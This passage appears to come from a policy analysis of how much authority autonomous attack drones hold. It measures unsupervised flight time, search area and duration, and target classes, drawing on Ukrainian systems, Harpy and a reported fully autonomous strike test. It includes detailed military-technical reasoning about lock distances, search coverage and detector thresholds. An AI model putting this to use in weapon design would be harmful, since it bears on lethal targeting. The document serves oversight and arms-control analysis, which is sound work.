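The claims of success come almost entirely from the seller. In its release, the company promised two to five times as many successful missions for 10 to 20 percent more money. It later claimed two to four times as many hits for about 10 percent more, and Defence Matters noted that nobody had published independent test data. Azhnyuk also cited preliminary results from one brigade, whose hit rate he said had risen from 20 to 80 percent. RBC-Ukraine mentions a trial in which all of the first ten launches hit. A drone that hits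 only three times in four would do the same in about one in eighteen such trials, and the difficulty of the targets matters as much as the number of hits. Shevchuk, who used the module in combat and was not selling it, called it effective but gave no figure.

Bumblebee is a complete quadcopter supplied by a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Its combat trials began in the winter of 2024–25. In January 2025 a Bumblebee flying under its own guidance stopped a moving supply truck, according to a test pilot, and in April two of them hit and immobilised an armoured vehicle that carried a jammer. *Ukranian Drones* quotes a sales pamphlet in which the manufacturer claims a direct-hit rate of over 70 percent for its terminal guidance. That rate may exclude drones that never got close enough to lock on to a target. The software highlights possible targets on the screen,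 often before the pilot notices them, but a person has to designate one before the drone attacks.

An attack in 2025 near Borysivka, an occupied village on the Russian border, illustrates unsupervised flight before impact. Russian jammers had already defeated two piloted drones sent against a warehouse where a Russian drone team was thought to be hiding. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Lipa then flew a Bumblebee over the site, and he and his navigator compared the picture with a digital map. Once they agreed on the building, Lipa flipped the switch that handed control to the software. The drone lost its link during the descent, kept flying and exploded against an outside wall. It is not known whether it harmed anyone.

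Time measured from the lock would start at Lipa's switch. Unsupervised time starts when the link is lost, if he could still have called the drone back until then. The New York Times account does not make clear whether he could, and it does not give the height, the speed or the moment the link failed. If the drone began its dive 500 metres away and flew at 20 metres per second, the unsupervised time was at most 25 seconds. A second drone streamed the impact live, so someone may have been watching throughout, but watching does not count as supervision if no command can reach the attacking drone.

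### LITAVR, an interceptor

LITAVR, built by the Ukrainian company F-Drones, has one of the longest lock distances of these systems, but Ukrainian units use it mainly against aircraft, such as Russian Shahed-type attack drones. The military began receiving it in autumn 2025, but Ukraine's government kept its specifications secret until June 2026. Drones built since March 2026 have terminal guidance as standard, and the company upgrades older ones.

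*Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works*, from the Ukrainian news site Censor.NET, reports that the lock works at up to two kilometres, depending on the weather, and gives the drone's top speed as 300 kilometres per hour, or 83 metres per second. *Intercepting targets at 350 km/h*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, gives a speed of 350 kilometres per hour. At 300 kilometres per hour, the drone covers two kilometres in 24 seconds. Against an aircraft flying at, say, 180 kilometres per hour, it would need 60 seconds from behind and 15 seconds head-on to close the same distance. A two-kilometre lock on an interceptor can therefore leave less time before impact than a one-kilometre lock on a slow FPV drone.

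The two sources also differ on what the pilot can do after the lock. According to Censor.NET, he still controls thrust and can detonate the drone remotely, so he can stop the attack as long as the link works. The ministry writes that he controls only the speed. Slowing down might let a Shahed escape, but it would not reliably save a hovering or parked target.

In July 2026 F-Drones presented a version that separates the lock from the decision to attack. According to LB.ua's *F-Drones unveils what it says is world's first fully autonomous quadcopter interceptor* (2026), the drone takes off, flies to coordinates supplied by radar and locks onto the target by itself. Several hundred metres from the target it slows down and keeps tracking until the operator presses "Intercept". The time of the lock therefore tells us very little about when supervision ends, because the drone can hold the lock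 for as long as the operator hesitates. If he can cancel after pressing the button, unsupervised flight begins even later, when the link fails. F-Drones released footage of a successful interception, but combat trials were still to come, and none of these accounts includes a hit rate.

High in the air, the danger during the last seconds is that another aircraft comes into view or that wreckage falls on people below, not that a pedestrian walks into the strike. The ministry notes, however, that LITAVR can also strike ground targets. A pedestrian could then come within range of its half-kilogram warhead, as with any other drone that attacks targets on the ground.

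The following table converts the published lock distances into upper limits on unsupervised flight time, assuming stationary targets and, except for LITAVR, a speed of 20 metres per second.

| System | Lock distance | Who gives the figure | Ceiling on unsupervised time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underdog, early versions | 400 m | The New York Times, on NORDA's module | 20 s |
| Underdog, summer 2025 | 2,000 m | The New York Times, on NORDA's module | 100 s |
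| TFL-1, company release | 500 m | The Fourth Law | 25 s |
| TFL-1, July 2026 | Up to 1,000 m | DroneXL, on the certified drone | 50 s |
| Bumblebee | No figure found | – | Unknown |
| LITAVR, 2026 | Up to 2,000 m | Censor.NET, relaying Defender Media | 24 s at 300 km/h |

### When a working link is not enough

An operator with a clear picture and a working link may still be unable to prevent the impact. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that signals were delayed by two to three seconds. If a child runs into the road three seconds before impact and the video is two seconds old, the operator sees her with one second left. In that second he has to understand what he sees and act on it, and the drone has to turn.

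A stricter measure adds these intervals to the result of the formula. With two seconds of delay, plus one second for the operator's reaction and one for the turn, even a drone with a perfect link has four seconds in which nobody can respond to anything new. That is 80 metres of flight at 20 metres per second, and about 330 metres at LITAVR's speed. The allowance varies widely. NORDA's test pilot pulled away just in front of a windshield, which he could hardly have done with a delay of two or three seconds, and he had planned the turn beforehand. Stating the allowance separately is therefore better than building one fixed number into every value.

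An operator may also fail to pay attention, which unsupervised flight time does not capture because it measures only whether a person could have intervened. A Ukrainian drone developer told Euromaidan Press that autonomy would let a single operator control strikes on several targets at once. If four drones dive at the same moment, each with a live link, the unsupervised time of all four is formally near zero, although the operator can watch only one of them closely.

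A link can also fail and return during an attack. In a 60-second dive, for example, it might fail after 10 seconds, return at 40 and fail for good at 50. The definition counts only the last 10 seconds as unsupervised, because the operator can still stop the attack just before them. But the operator also has no control during the 30-second gap, and has only 10 seconds after the picture returns to work out what has changed. For such flights, the longest gap is worth reporting alongside the unsupervised time.

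VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting system that CSIS examined, has a cruise mode that holds height, speed and direction through a jammed zone until the pilot regains control on the other side. If the pilot then finds and locks a target, the time in cruise mode does not count towards unsupervised time. After the lock, he can still nudge the drone with the control stick while the link lasts, but he loses the power to stop the attack before he loses the link, because a nudge has less effect closer to the target. If the software does not correct it, a two-degree nudge moves the point of impact by about 17 metres from 500 metres away, but by less than two metres from 50 metres away.

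Either the video channel or the command channel can fail first. If the video fails, the operator can still abort, but he sees nothing new that would give him a reason to. If the command channel fails, he may see the whole dive without being able to change it. Unsupervised flight time is defined by the power to stop the attack, so it starts when the command channel is lost. An analyst who has only the video recording cannot tell when that happened, because the picture can stay clear to the last frame even if the command channel failed long before.

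Even a purely piloted drone can have a short unsupervised time. If a jammer cuts the link when the drone is 40 metres from its target and flying at 20 metres per second, momentum can carry it to the target in two seconds. Fibre-optic control removes most of this unsupervised time, which is one reason the wider shift to such drones matters for the measurement. While the fibre is intact, unsupervised time stays near zero, apart from the time the pilot takes to react and the drone takes to turn. If the fibre breaks on a drone that also has terminal guidance and a lock, unsupervised time rises to the remaining distance divided by the closing speed.

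## Size of the search area and duration of the search

Search area and duration matter only when the drone's software has to find an object itself, because a drone that only follows a target lock does not search. Published figures such as range and endurance are easy to mistake for these two measures.

### Areas and times within a single flight

A hypothetical drone flies at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres per hour) and can stay in the air for an hour. Its camera covers a strip of ground 200 metres wide. The crew sends it to a place 45 kilometres away and allows it to attack trucks there for 10 minutes. This flight involves four different areas.

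| Area | What it covers | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Everywhere the drone could get to before its battery runs out | 25,400 km² |
| Corridor | The strip under the camera on the way out | 9 km² |
| Search area | The ground within which the drone may itself choose an object to attack | 6 km² |
| Area swept | The ground the camera examines during the search | 3 km² |

Only the search area measures how much freedom the crew has given the software to choose the location. The drone's reach is over 4,000 times as large, but it depends on the battery and airframe, and a piloted drone could have the same reach. The area swept measures how thoroughly the drone searched, and it can exceed the search area because a drone may cross the same ground several times.

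In the example, the drone flies over trucks in the corridor on its way to the final box but is not allowed to attack them. If the crew switched the search on at launch, every truck under the flight path would be at risk, and the search area would grow from 6 to 15 square kilometres. Anyone who reports a search area therefore has to know where the permission to attack begins, as well as the borders of the final box.

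The drone can fly for 60 minutes, and the flight out takes 30. The crew set the search duration to 10 minutes but could have allowed up to 30, the flight time left on arrival. If the search area were 80 kilometres away, the flight out would take 53 minutes and leave less than seven for searching. The longest possible search therefore depends on the distance to the search area, and a manufacturer would have to state it for a particular distance.

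Reference works mostly list quantities that don't measure machine authority. The Vertical Flight Society's *Database of One-Way Attack Drones* (2023) has columns for range, endurance, ceiling and maximum speed, but none for search area or search duration. Loiter time is also a poor substitute for search duration because, as the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Loitering Munitions* (2017) points out, it may only give a person longer to decide what to strike.

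Some drones can operate either fully autonomously or with a person in the loop. The Israeli manufacturer IAI lists both modes for its Mini Harpy, along with a range of 100 kilometres and an endurance of at least 80 minutes. In autonomous mode, the drone can search for roughly 80 minutes at most, minus the time it takes to fly to the search area.

In C4ISRNET's *Five questions on autonomous weapons and the future of war*, Paul Scharre, a former U.S. Army Ranger who has written widely on autonomous weapons, distinguishes two periods. The first runs from when a person authorises an attack until the weapon carries it out, which he puts at perhaps 90 minutes for a cruise missile. The second is the time in which a weapon may still engage a target, and it ends when the weapon becomes inactive. A cruise missile does not loiter, so its second period ends at impact.

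Both periods matter for the invented drone. Its crew authorises the attack at launch, and the drone may strike at any time between the 30th and the 40th minute. The search lasts 10 minutes, but the crew's knowledge of the road could be 40 minutes old when the drone hits a truck. The flight out lengthens the time between the crew's judgement and the strike without giving the software any more choice.

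How long a drone can fly does not always limit how long it can search, either. Brookings mentions that some loitering munitions can land inert and fly again after refuelling. A drone whose battery lasts 20 minutes in flight could search for many hours if it landed beside a road, kept its camera and software running, and took off when a truck came past.

### How much ground the sensor examines

The area swept is a simple product:

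area swept = width of view × speed × time

The invented drone searches a strip 200 metres wide at 25 metres per second, so it sweeps 0.3 square kilometres a minute and 3 square kilometres in 10 minutes.

The width of the camera's view depends on its lens and height. If the camera from the lock-distance example, with 640 pixels and a 90-degree view, points straight down from 100 metres, it covers a width of 200 metres on the ground, and a six-metre truck spans about 19 pixels. At twice the height, the drone sweeps twice as much ground per minute, but the truck shrinks to about 10 pixels and is harder to recognise. Flying faster also sweeps more ground, but each object stays in the picture for less time. If the view is also 200 metres long, that time falls from eight seconds at 25 metres per second to four seconds at 50. A drone maker can therefore increase the area swept without making the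 drone any better at finding trucks.

The formula also assumes that the drone spends its whole search time sweeping new ground. In their U.S. Air Force Institute of Technology thesis, *Development, Test, and Evaluation of Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Cheney and King (2020) simulated one or two aircraft searching a wide area. The aircraft searched at one altitude and descended to a lower one to confirm what they had found. In one version, an aircraft broke off its search whenever its partner reported a target. An aircraft does not cover its search pattern while it is confirming an object, so the formula gives an upper limit for such drones. Cheney and King scored the area searched and the percentage of targets detected separately, since a drone can search the whole area and still miss half of the targets.

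Radar-seeking drones detect radar transmissions instead of filming a strip of ground, and their detection range depends on the power and direction of the radar's beam. Suppose that such a drone can detect a certain radar from 20 kilometres on either side and flies at 185 kilometres per hour. It then sweeps 7,400 square kilometres an hour, about 400 times as much as the hypothetical camera drone. But it cannot detect a silent radar however often it flies past, so the time it spends waiting for radars to transmit matters a great deal. Its search area is therefore not directly comparable with that of a drone looking for trucks.

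### The random-search formula

The mathematician Bernard Koopman helped found search theory during the Second World War, when the U.S. Navy needed to know how best to look for submarines. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Review of Search Theory* (2001) covers its use in search and rescue. Koopman's random-search formula gives the chance that a searcher passes over an object whose position in the area is unknown.

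Suppose that a truck is parked somewhere in the 6 square kilometres and the drone wanders about at random. Cut the ten-minute flight into 1,000 short pieces, each of which sweeps one-thousandth of the 3 square kilometres. One piece has a chance of 0.003 ÷ 6, or 0.05 percent, of passing over the truck. It therefore misses with a chance of 99.95 percent. If each piece is independent of the others, the chance that all 1,000 miss is 0.9995 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, which comes to about 0.61. As the pieces get shorter, the result settles at exp(−0.5), where exp(x) means the number 2.718... raised to the power x. The exponent is simply the area swept divided by the search area, with a minus sign:

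P = 1 − exp(−area swept ÷ search area)

For the ten-minute search, P is 1 − exp(−3 ÷ 6), or 39 percent. In 40 minutes the drone sweeps 12 square kilometres, and P rises to 1 − exp(−12 ÷ 6), or 86 percent. Quadrupling the search duration slightly more than doubles P, because the drone increasingly flies over ground it has already seen.

A drone that flew in parallel lanes would do better because it would not search any ground twice. The table below compares the two ways of searching the same 6 square kilometres.

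| Search duration | Area swept | Chance with random flight | Chance with perfect lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3 km² | 39% | 50% |
| 20 minutes | 6 km² | 63% | 100% |
| 40 minutes | 12 km² | 86% | 100% |

Most real searches of open ground probably fall between the two columns, because wind and navigation errors make lanes overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. A search can also fall below the random column. A drone that keeps circling one crossroads may never see the far corner of its search area, while a truck at the crossroads is almost certain to come into view.

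The formula gives the chance that the drone passes over the truck, but the software must also recognise it. If the software recognises seven trucks in ten, the 200-metre view can be treated as 140 metres wide, which lowers the chance of finding the truck within ten minutes from 39 to 30 percent. This correction assumes that each pass has an independent chance of success. It would overestimate the chance if the software missed the truck because of tree cover, which would still be there on the next pass.

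When targets move, the calculation must use the drone's speed relative to them. A quadcopter that hovers above a crossroads for half an hour sees every truck that drives through, but because its own speed is zero, the formula counts only the area it saw at the start. The thesis *A mathematical model for calculating non detection probability* used a computer simulation of a motionless searcher in the centre of an area and a target that travels in straight stretches, changing direction between them. When the stretches were long compared with the size of the area, the target's chance of escaping detection approached the general form of Koopman's formula. A hovering drone with a search area of a few hectares and a long search duration can therefore be as dangerous to traffic as a moving one.

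### Why neither number is enough without the other

The next table shows how the chance that the drone passes over one particular parked truck changes with the size of the area and the length of the search. The camera and speed stay the same.

| Search area | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 km² | 86% | Nearly 100% |
| 6 km² | 39% | 86% |
| 24 km² | 12% | 39% |

If an army announced only a search area of 24 square kilometres, people might be more alarmed than they should be, because a drone with 10 minutes to search can examine at most an eighth of that area. A search duration of 40 minutes is also hard to interpret without knowing the area. In that time, the drone will cross each spot in a 1.5-square-kilometre area eight times on average and find almost anything that stays there, but it will probably miss a given truck in an area of 24 square kilometres.

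The percentage cannot replace the search area and duration. A search of 6 square kilometres for 10 minutes and a search of 24 square kilometres for 40 minutes both give 39 percent, but in the larger search the crew has to know what is on four times as much ground, and its judgement has to remain valid for four times as long.

The hunting drone from the earlier comparison with levels of autonomy had 30 minutes to search 20 square kilometres. With the camera and speed used here, it would sweep 9 square kilometres and have a 36 percent chance of passing over a given truck. Although the truck's owner might find that chance tolerable, the crew has to consider every vehicle in the area because the drone will attack the first acceptable one it meets.

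A search tends to be shorter when the area contains more targets. A drone that searches 6 square kilometres at random, covering 0.3 square kilometres a minute, takes 20 minutes on average to pass over a single parked truck. With four trucks in the area, it takes five minutes on average to reach the first. A short search in a video may therefore mean only that the area contained many targets.

### HARM and Harpy

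Military engineers have used long and short searches against the same kind of target for decades. Brookings compares two anti-radar weapons, the American HARM (high-speed anti-radiation missile) and the Israeli Harpy drone. Scharre and Horowitz (2015) use the same two weapons in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* to explain how a homing weapon differs from a loitering one.

| | HARM | Harpy |
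|---|---|---|
| Maximum range | 90 km | 500 km |
| Top speed | Over 1,200 km/h | 185 km/h |
| Time in the air | About 4.5 minutes | At least 2.7 hours |
| What the crew must know at launch | Which radar to attack | Roughly where radars may appear |

Scharre and Horowitz calculated the times by dividing range by speed, so they cover the whole flight, not just the search. A Harpy that had to fly 200 kilometres at top speed to reach its search area would arrive after 65 minutes and have a little over an hour and a half left. If the area were 400 kilometres away, it would have about half an hour left. The HARM spends most of its few minutes of flight closing in on a radar that the crew has already picked out.

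The ranges also don't give the search areas. Circles with radii of 90 and 500 kilometres would cover about 25,000 and 785,000 square kilometres, but each circle shows only how far the weapon can fly. *Between Killer Robots and Flawless AI*, from the Washington policy institute CEPA, explains that the Harpy attacks only within a holding area and a range of radio frequencies that an operator has selected beforehand. If that area were a square with 20-kilometre sides, it would cover 400 square kilometres, or about 0.05 percent of the larger circle. Scharre and Horowitz refer to a "broad geographic area" but don't give its size.

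Scharre and Horowitz point out that a loitering weapon may have no better sensor or software than a homing missile. The missile has so little time and covers so little ground that a crew would waste it by firing it without a known target. If no radar is transmitting in front of it, the missile runs out of fuel and crashes. The Harpy, a loitering weapon, can search more ground and wait for a radar to switch on, so its crew doesn't need to know of a particular target before launch. Scharre and Horowitz conclude that a person has chosen the missile's target, while the Harpy chooses its own.

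The conclusion is persuasive for these two weapons because they differ so much. It would be harder to apply to a missile that could circle for 15 minutes over a small valley. Scharre and Horowitz's definitions don't specify how many minutes or kilometres would make a homing missile a loitering one, and any such threshold would look arbitrary. Recording the search area and duration avoids the need for a threshold.

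Older weapons show the same contrast. In the Second World War, the German Zaunkönig torpedo ran straight for 400 metres before its acoustic seeker switched on. A submarine crew aimed it at a ship they had already found, so the seeker only corrected the aim. By contrast, the United States had an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk cruise missile in the 1980s that could loiter and search, but withdrew it in the 1990s. The Center for a New American Security's *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* (2014) identified only the Harpy as a wide-area weapon of this type then in use, and described its technology as not particularly sophisticated. Engineers had known for decades how to build such a weapon, so a large search area is poor evidence that a drone has advanced software. It may only mean that an army was willing to let a simple sensor search for a long time.

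The Harpy's endurance seems to have increased since then. Palladyne AI's *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* advertises missions of up to nine hours, more than three times the older figure. This is a seller's claim about the whole mission, so the flight to the search area must be subtracted before the figure can be compared with a search duration.

### Ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar

In June 2026 Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, a co-owner of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described what may be the first deliberate use of small drones to search an area and kill people in it without supervision. According to New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (10 June 2026), he said at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy that a test two years earlier had involved drones set to destroy anything in a given area.

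dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* relays the details. The crew programmed ten quadcopters to fly 3 to 5 kilometres in about 10 minutes and then to switch to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which an onboard model looked for targets. "Whatever is found there, in this particular area, will be dead," he said. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) adds that the drones had no connection to their operators, not even a video signal. Piloted drones flew to the area afterwards, and Kokhanovskyy gave the result as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

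Neither dev.ua nor Tom's Hardware gives the length of the search or the size of the search area. The 10 minutes and 3 to 5 kilometres in dev.ua's account describe the flight out, not the search. They imply a speed of 5 to 8 metres per second, which is rather slow for a flight out, since small multicopters can fly at 31 metres per second. The drones may have carried heavy loads or flown cautiously to find their way by camera, or the 10 minutes may be a loose figure that includes something else.

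Because these numbers are missing, the result could have come from very different searches. Suppose that each drone searched for 10 minutes at 10 metres per second with a view 100 metres wide, and that none ended its search early by hitting something. Each would sweep 0.6 square kilometres, for a total of 6 across the ten drones. In an area of 1 square kilometre, they would have been almost certain to pass over any given truck. The chance would have been 63 percent in 6 square kilometres and 26 percent in 20. Two soldiers and a truck could therefore be anything from a small part of what was in the search area to nearly all of it, depending on the area's size.

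The unsupervised time is slightly easier to bound. If the drones had no connection from launch, nobody could have stopped them for at least the 10-minute flight out plus the duration of the search. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says that the drones cut their link, which could mean they had one for part of the way. The unsupervised time would then be shorter.

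Small Wars Journal traces the claim to Kokhanovskyy alone and notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it and probably will not. The later reconnaissance flights are not independent support, because Kokhanovskyy also reported what they found. Even genuine footage of two bodies and a burnt truck could not prove that the software chose them, because artillery and piloted drones were also killing people in that sector.

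He had reasons both to say the test worked and to keep quiet about it. According to dev.ua, Ukraine's government reportedly forbids the use of artificial intelligence in the last stage of attacks on people, and Kokhanovskyy blames existing restrictions for the lack of progress since the test. Tom's Hardware reports that officials at the same event spoke of talks with defence companies about loosening the rules. As a supplier, he gains if people believe the forbidden mode works. But his account also exposed him to the charge of having helped to kill people in a way that his own government does not allow.

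Another possible reason the project stopped is that keeping people in the loop works better. According to Tom's Hardware, one academic who spoke to New Scientist concluded that the test must have shown this. If each drone carried its own warhead, hitting two soldiers and a truck with ten drones would be a modest result. But piloted drones often miss too, and nobody can say whether ten pilots would have done better without knowing how many targets were in the area.

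The reported date and place of the test are also hard to reconcile. Two years before June 2026 is mid-2024, when Russia already held Bakhmut and was attacking Chasiv Yar, the next town to the west. If the test took place during a Ukrainian counteroffensive near Bakhmut, 2023 is more likely, because Ukraine counterattacked around the city that year. Small Wars Journal places the test near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, while dev.ua names both towns. dev.ua also mentions separate reports from 2023 of Ukrainian drones that found and attacked vehicles by themselves, and someone may have confused the two episodes. The year matters for any account of how these drones developed, so the safest entry is "2023 or 2024, reported by the maker".

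An authority profile would record the test's search area and search duration as above zero but of unknown size. If Kokhanovskyy is right, this still distinguishes these drones from ones that only follow a locked target. It is not enough to determine whether a later drone searches for longer or over a larger area.

### When the real area is larger than the programmed one

A crew draws the search area on a map, but the drone can keep to that area only as accurately as it can measure its own position. Satellite navigation is usually accurate to within a few metres.

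When jamming blocks satellite signals, a drone can estimate its position by adding up its movements since the last reliable fix, using motion sensors, a compass and sometimes a camera. Small errors accumulate. If the drone misjudges its speed over the ground by half a metre per second, perhaps because of a crosswind it cannot measure, it will be 300 metres off after 10 minutes and 1.2 kilometres off after 40. A compass error of two degrees puts it 175 metres to one side after 5 kilometres, and almost 1.6 kilometres to one side after the 45 kilometres of the invented flight.

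Such an error moves the whole search area. On any one flight the drone still searches 6 square kilometres, but not the 6 the crew intended. The crew cannot know the direction of the error in advance, so it has to consider everywhere the displaced area might lie. For a square search area of 6 square kilometres, the ground at risk grows as follows.

| Largest position error | Ground where the drone might attack |
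|---|---|
| None | 6 km² |
| 100 m | 7.0 km² |
| 300 m | 9.2 km² |
| 1,200 m | 22.3 km² |

The 300 and 1,200 metres are the drift from the example after 10 and 40 minutes. If a drone has no satellite navigation, a longer search therefore puts more ground at risk as well as giving the drone more time, which is another reason to report duration and area together. The same error enlarges a small area proportionally more than a large one. With an error of 300 metres, the ground at risk is about one and a half times as large as a programmed area of 6 square kilometres, but about two and a half times as large as one of 1 square kilometre.

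A crew could allow for the error by programming a smaller box. To keep a drone with an error of up to 300 metres inside the original 6 square kilometres, the crew would have to programme a square of 3.4 square kilometres. With an error of 1.2 kilometres, the box would shrink to about 50 metres on each side, leaving practically nothing to search. A legal limit on area would therefore also require accurate navigation, because a drone that cannot find its position within a few hundred metres cannot comply with a tight limit.

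Comparing the ground with stored pictures can correct the drift, because each good match resets the error. Red Dragon, an attack drone from the American company AeroVironment with a range of over 248 miles (400 kilometres), navigates this way without satellites, according to SOFX's *Army Buys Red Dragon Strike Drone as Lethal Autonomy Rules Remain Undefined*. The method works best over ground with distinctive features. Snow, open water and large uniform fields offer little to compare, and shelling can make a village look unlike its picture. A wrong match may be worse than none, because it can shift the drone's estimated position to another place that looks similar. A manufacturer's statement that a drone can fly without satellites therefore does not show how large its position error may be.

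False satellite signals can cause even larger errors. A drone's software can detect jamming because the drone loses its position, but a transmitter that imitates satellites gives it a wrong position. The drone may then search a place far from the box on the map while its own record shows that it never left the box.

Even a drone with perfect navigation can attack outside its search area. If the boundary applies to the drone and not to its target, a drone flying along the edge with a 200-metre-wide view can select a truck 100 metres outside the area. Around a square search area of 6 square kilometres, this adds about 1 square kilometre in which the drone can attack. A camera angled forward covers ground much further out. A target can also leave the area after the software selects it. A truck travelling at 80 kilometres per hour covers 440 metres in 20 seconds, and the drone will follow it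 out unless the software breaks off the attack at the boundary.

The place where the search starts can also shift. The accounts of Kokhanovskyy's test do not make clear whether his drones switched to attack mode on reaching a position or after a set time. A timer is easier to build and needs no satellites, but wind changes how far the drone flies before the timer runs out. A drone meant to cover 5 kilometres in 10 minutes, at about 8 metres per second, would cover only 2.6 kilometres against a steady headwind of 4 metres per second. Close to the front, it might then start searching over its own side's trenches.

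The software that keeps the drone inside its search area may also fail altogether. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that the damage an autonomous system can do depends on the task, the surroundings and the time that passes before a person can correct a failure. If a drone has no link, nobody can correct a failure until the search ends. If the invented drone ignored its boundary and flew in a straight line, it could be 15 kilometres away after 10 minutes and 60 kilometres away after 40. A timer that disarms the warhead after 10 minutes would limit the drone's armed flight to 15 kilometres even if navigation failed completely, provided that the timer does not depend on the same software.

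## Range of target classes

Inside its search area, a drone attacks only objects that its software assigns to a permitted target class. A drone that may attack only radars can fly over a busy market for an hour without identifying a target, while one that may attack any vehicle will probably find a target in the first minute. This fourth measure is harder to quantify than time or area because target classes are descriptions, which have no common unit.

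### How software comes to have target classes

The simplest classes are lists of radio signals. Each type of radar sends out pulses on certain frequencies, with a typical length and spacing. The seeker on an anti-radar drone measures the pulses it receives and compares them with values in its memory. The Harpy's target class is whatever transmits in the frequency bands its crew has set, and the drone can break off its attack if the signal disappears, as Bode and Watts explain in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023). An engineer with the list can work out which radars would match, including any civilian or friendly ones.

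A camera drone needs an image detector, which learns its classes from examples. People first draw boxes around objects in many pictures and label each box. A neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers, then guesses the boxes and labels. The training software measures the error in the guesses, changes the numbers slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times. *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (Shuvo, Panth and colleagues, 2026) used 1,700 drone images with just over 4,100 labelled objects in seven classes: artillery, missiles, radars, multiple rocket launchers, soldiers, tanks and vehicles.

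In flight, the network returns boxes for each video frame, each box with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1, such as "truck, 0.83". The software discards every box that scores below a threshold. If a drone may choose its own targets, it attacks when a remaining box belongs to a permitted class.

A truck score of 0.83 reflects how strongly the pixels resemble the trucks in the training pictures, not an 83 percent probability that the object is a truck. A network can give a high score to a kind of object that was not in those pictures. Engineers can check whether objects that score about 0.8 are trucks eight times in ten, but the result holds only for pictures like the ones they tested.

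A drone that headed for the closest match to its stored images, as UNN describes, would always find a target. If it were searching for trucks on a road that had only tractors, it would attack the tractor that looked most like a truck. A minimum similarity threshold might prevent that attack.

Bode and Watts cite the principle that operators should understand everything that falls within a target profile, including objects nobody meant to attack. This is feasible when the profile is a list of frequencies but much harder when it is a neural network, because operators cannot tell from the network's parameters what it will classify as a truck and can only find out by testing it on images.

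### Naming an object and having permission to attack it

A detector can often identify more classes than the drone may attack. The Ukrainian company ZIR System sells a module that, according to CSIS, can identify infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, air-defence systems, artillery, armoured vehicles and tanks. A class for civilian vehicles can help the software avoid attacking them, because a detector that was not trained to recognise minivans may mistake one for a small military truck. The same class would also let a crew attack minivans if the settings allowed it, and CSIS does not report which of the eight classes the software may attack without an operator.

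A drone's design limit includes every class its model can recognise, and its mission setting includes those the crew permits. Changing the permitted classes may take a few seconds in a menu. Adding a class to the model requires new labelled pictures and more training, though Ukrainian companies deliberately build small models on small datasets so that they can retrain them quickly. A class list needs a date because retraining can make it outdated.

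*Smart weapons*, an August 2026 statement by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, shows how easily the target classes a drone detects can be confused with those it may attack by itself. It describes networks that detect "equipment and personnel" and a training collection of 5 million battlefield frames that includes infantry. It also says that a human operator makes the final decision on selecting and engaging a target. The infantry in the training frames therefore doesn't prove that any drone is allowed to attack soldiers by itself.

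The ministry's June 2026 statement on mid-range strike drones is harder to reconcile with that assurance. Glavcom's *ШІ проти ворожого тилу* (2026) quotes the ministry as saying that the software takes over when the drone reaches its assigned area, picks out the required object and locks onto it automatically. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Middle-strike operations* (2026) names three such drones, the FP-2, Hornet and Bulava, that can scan the terrain and identify targets independently in the last kilometres. The assurance and the statement can both be true if an operator still confirms the attack, or if "decision" means that the crew chose a class and an area before launch, in which case the software chose the object.

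### Why a count of classes fails

The number of target classes is a poor measure of their range because it mostly reflects how someone divided up the labels. A drone with ten classes, each a different type of tank, has a far narrower range of targets than a drone with the single class "vehicle".

In collections of everyday drone pictures, too, the number of classes is a poor measure of how much a drone could attack. *DroneScan-YOLO* (2026), a paper on detecting small objects, uses VisDrone, a set of images from 14 Chinese cities with 471,266 labelled objects in ten classes. Two of the classes, "pedestrian" and "people", both cover human beings. Cars are by far the most common objects, while bicycles and tricycles are scarce. A drone that could attack only cars would therefore have more targets in those cities than one that could attack bicycles, tricycles and tricycles with awnings, even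 though it would have one target class instead of three.

Class names are also unreliable. The collection that Shuvo and colleagues used has separate classes for "vehicle", "tank" and "multiple rocket launcher", so "vehicle" evidently means vehicles other than those two. Another developer's "vehicle" class might include tanks and rocket launchers.

### Four better descriptions

Four properties of a target class are more informative than the number of classes: the share of objects in a typical scene that would qualify, whether the class includes people, whether most of its members are civilian, and whether an object must be moving or emitting to qualify.

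The table tests the four descriptions by applying them to six possible permissions. The example is a hypothetical road behind the front with 100 objects that a camera could pick out: 10 military trucks, 20 civilian trucks, 50 civilian cars, and 20 wrecks and piles of debris.

| Permitted class | Share of the 100 objects | People on foot | Mostly civilian | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten types of tank | 0% | No | No | None |
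| Radars in a military band | 0% | No | No | Must be transmitting |
| Military trucks | 10% | No | No | None |
| Trucks | 30% | No | Yes | None |
| Vehicles | 80% | No | Yes | None |
| Anything warm that moves | Depends on traffic | Yes | Yes | Must be moving |

The share is far lower for the ten tank types than for "vehicles", as it should be. But it changes with the scene, and for tanks it is 100 percent in a field that contains nothing but one tank. The share is therefore useful only with a description of the scene, and drones can be compared only on the same scene. It also does not reflect what the objects are, since ten ambulances on the road would give the same 10 percent as the ten military trucks.

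Checking whether most members of a class are civilian corrects for this. A class for propane tanks, like the one reportedly found in drone wreckage in Zaporizhzhia, might cover very few objects in a scene, yet most of them would be civilian. The answer is less clear for trucks near the front, where most may belong to an army. Bode and Watts would avoid such judgements by limiting these weapons to objects that are military by nature, which would allow the battle tanks in the table and exclude the general class of trucks.

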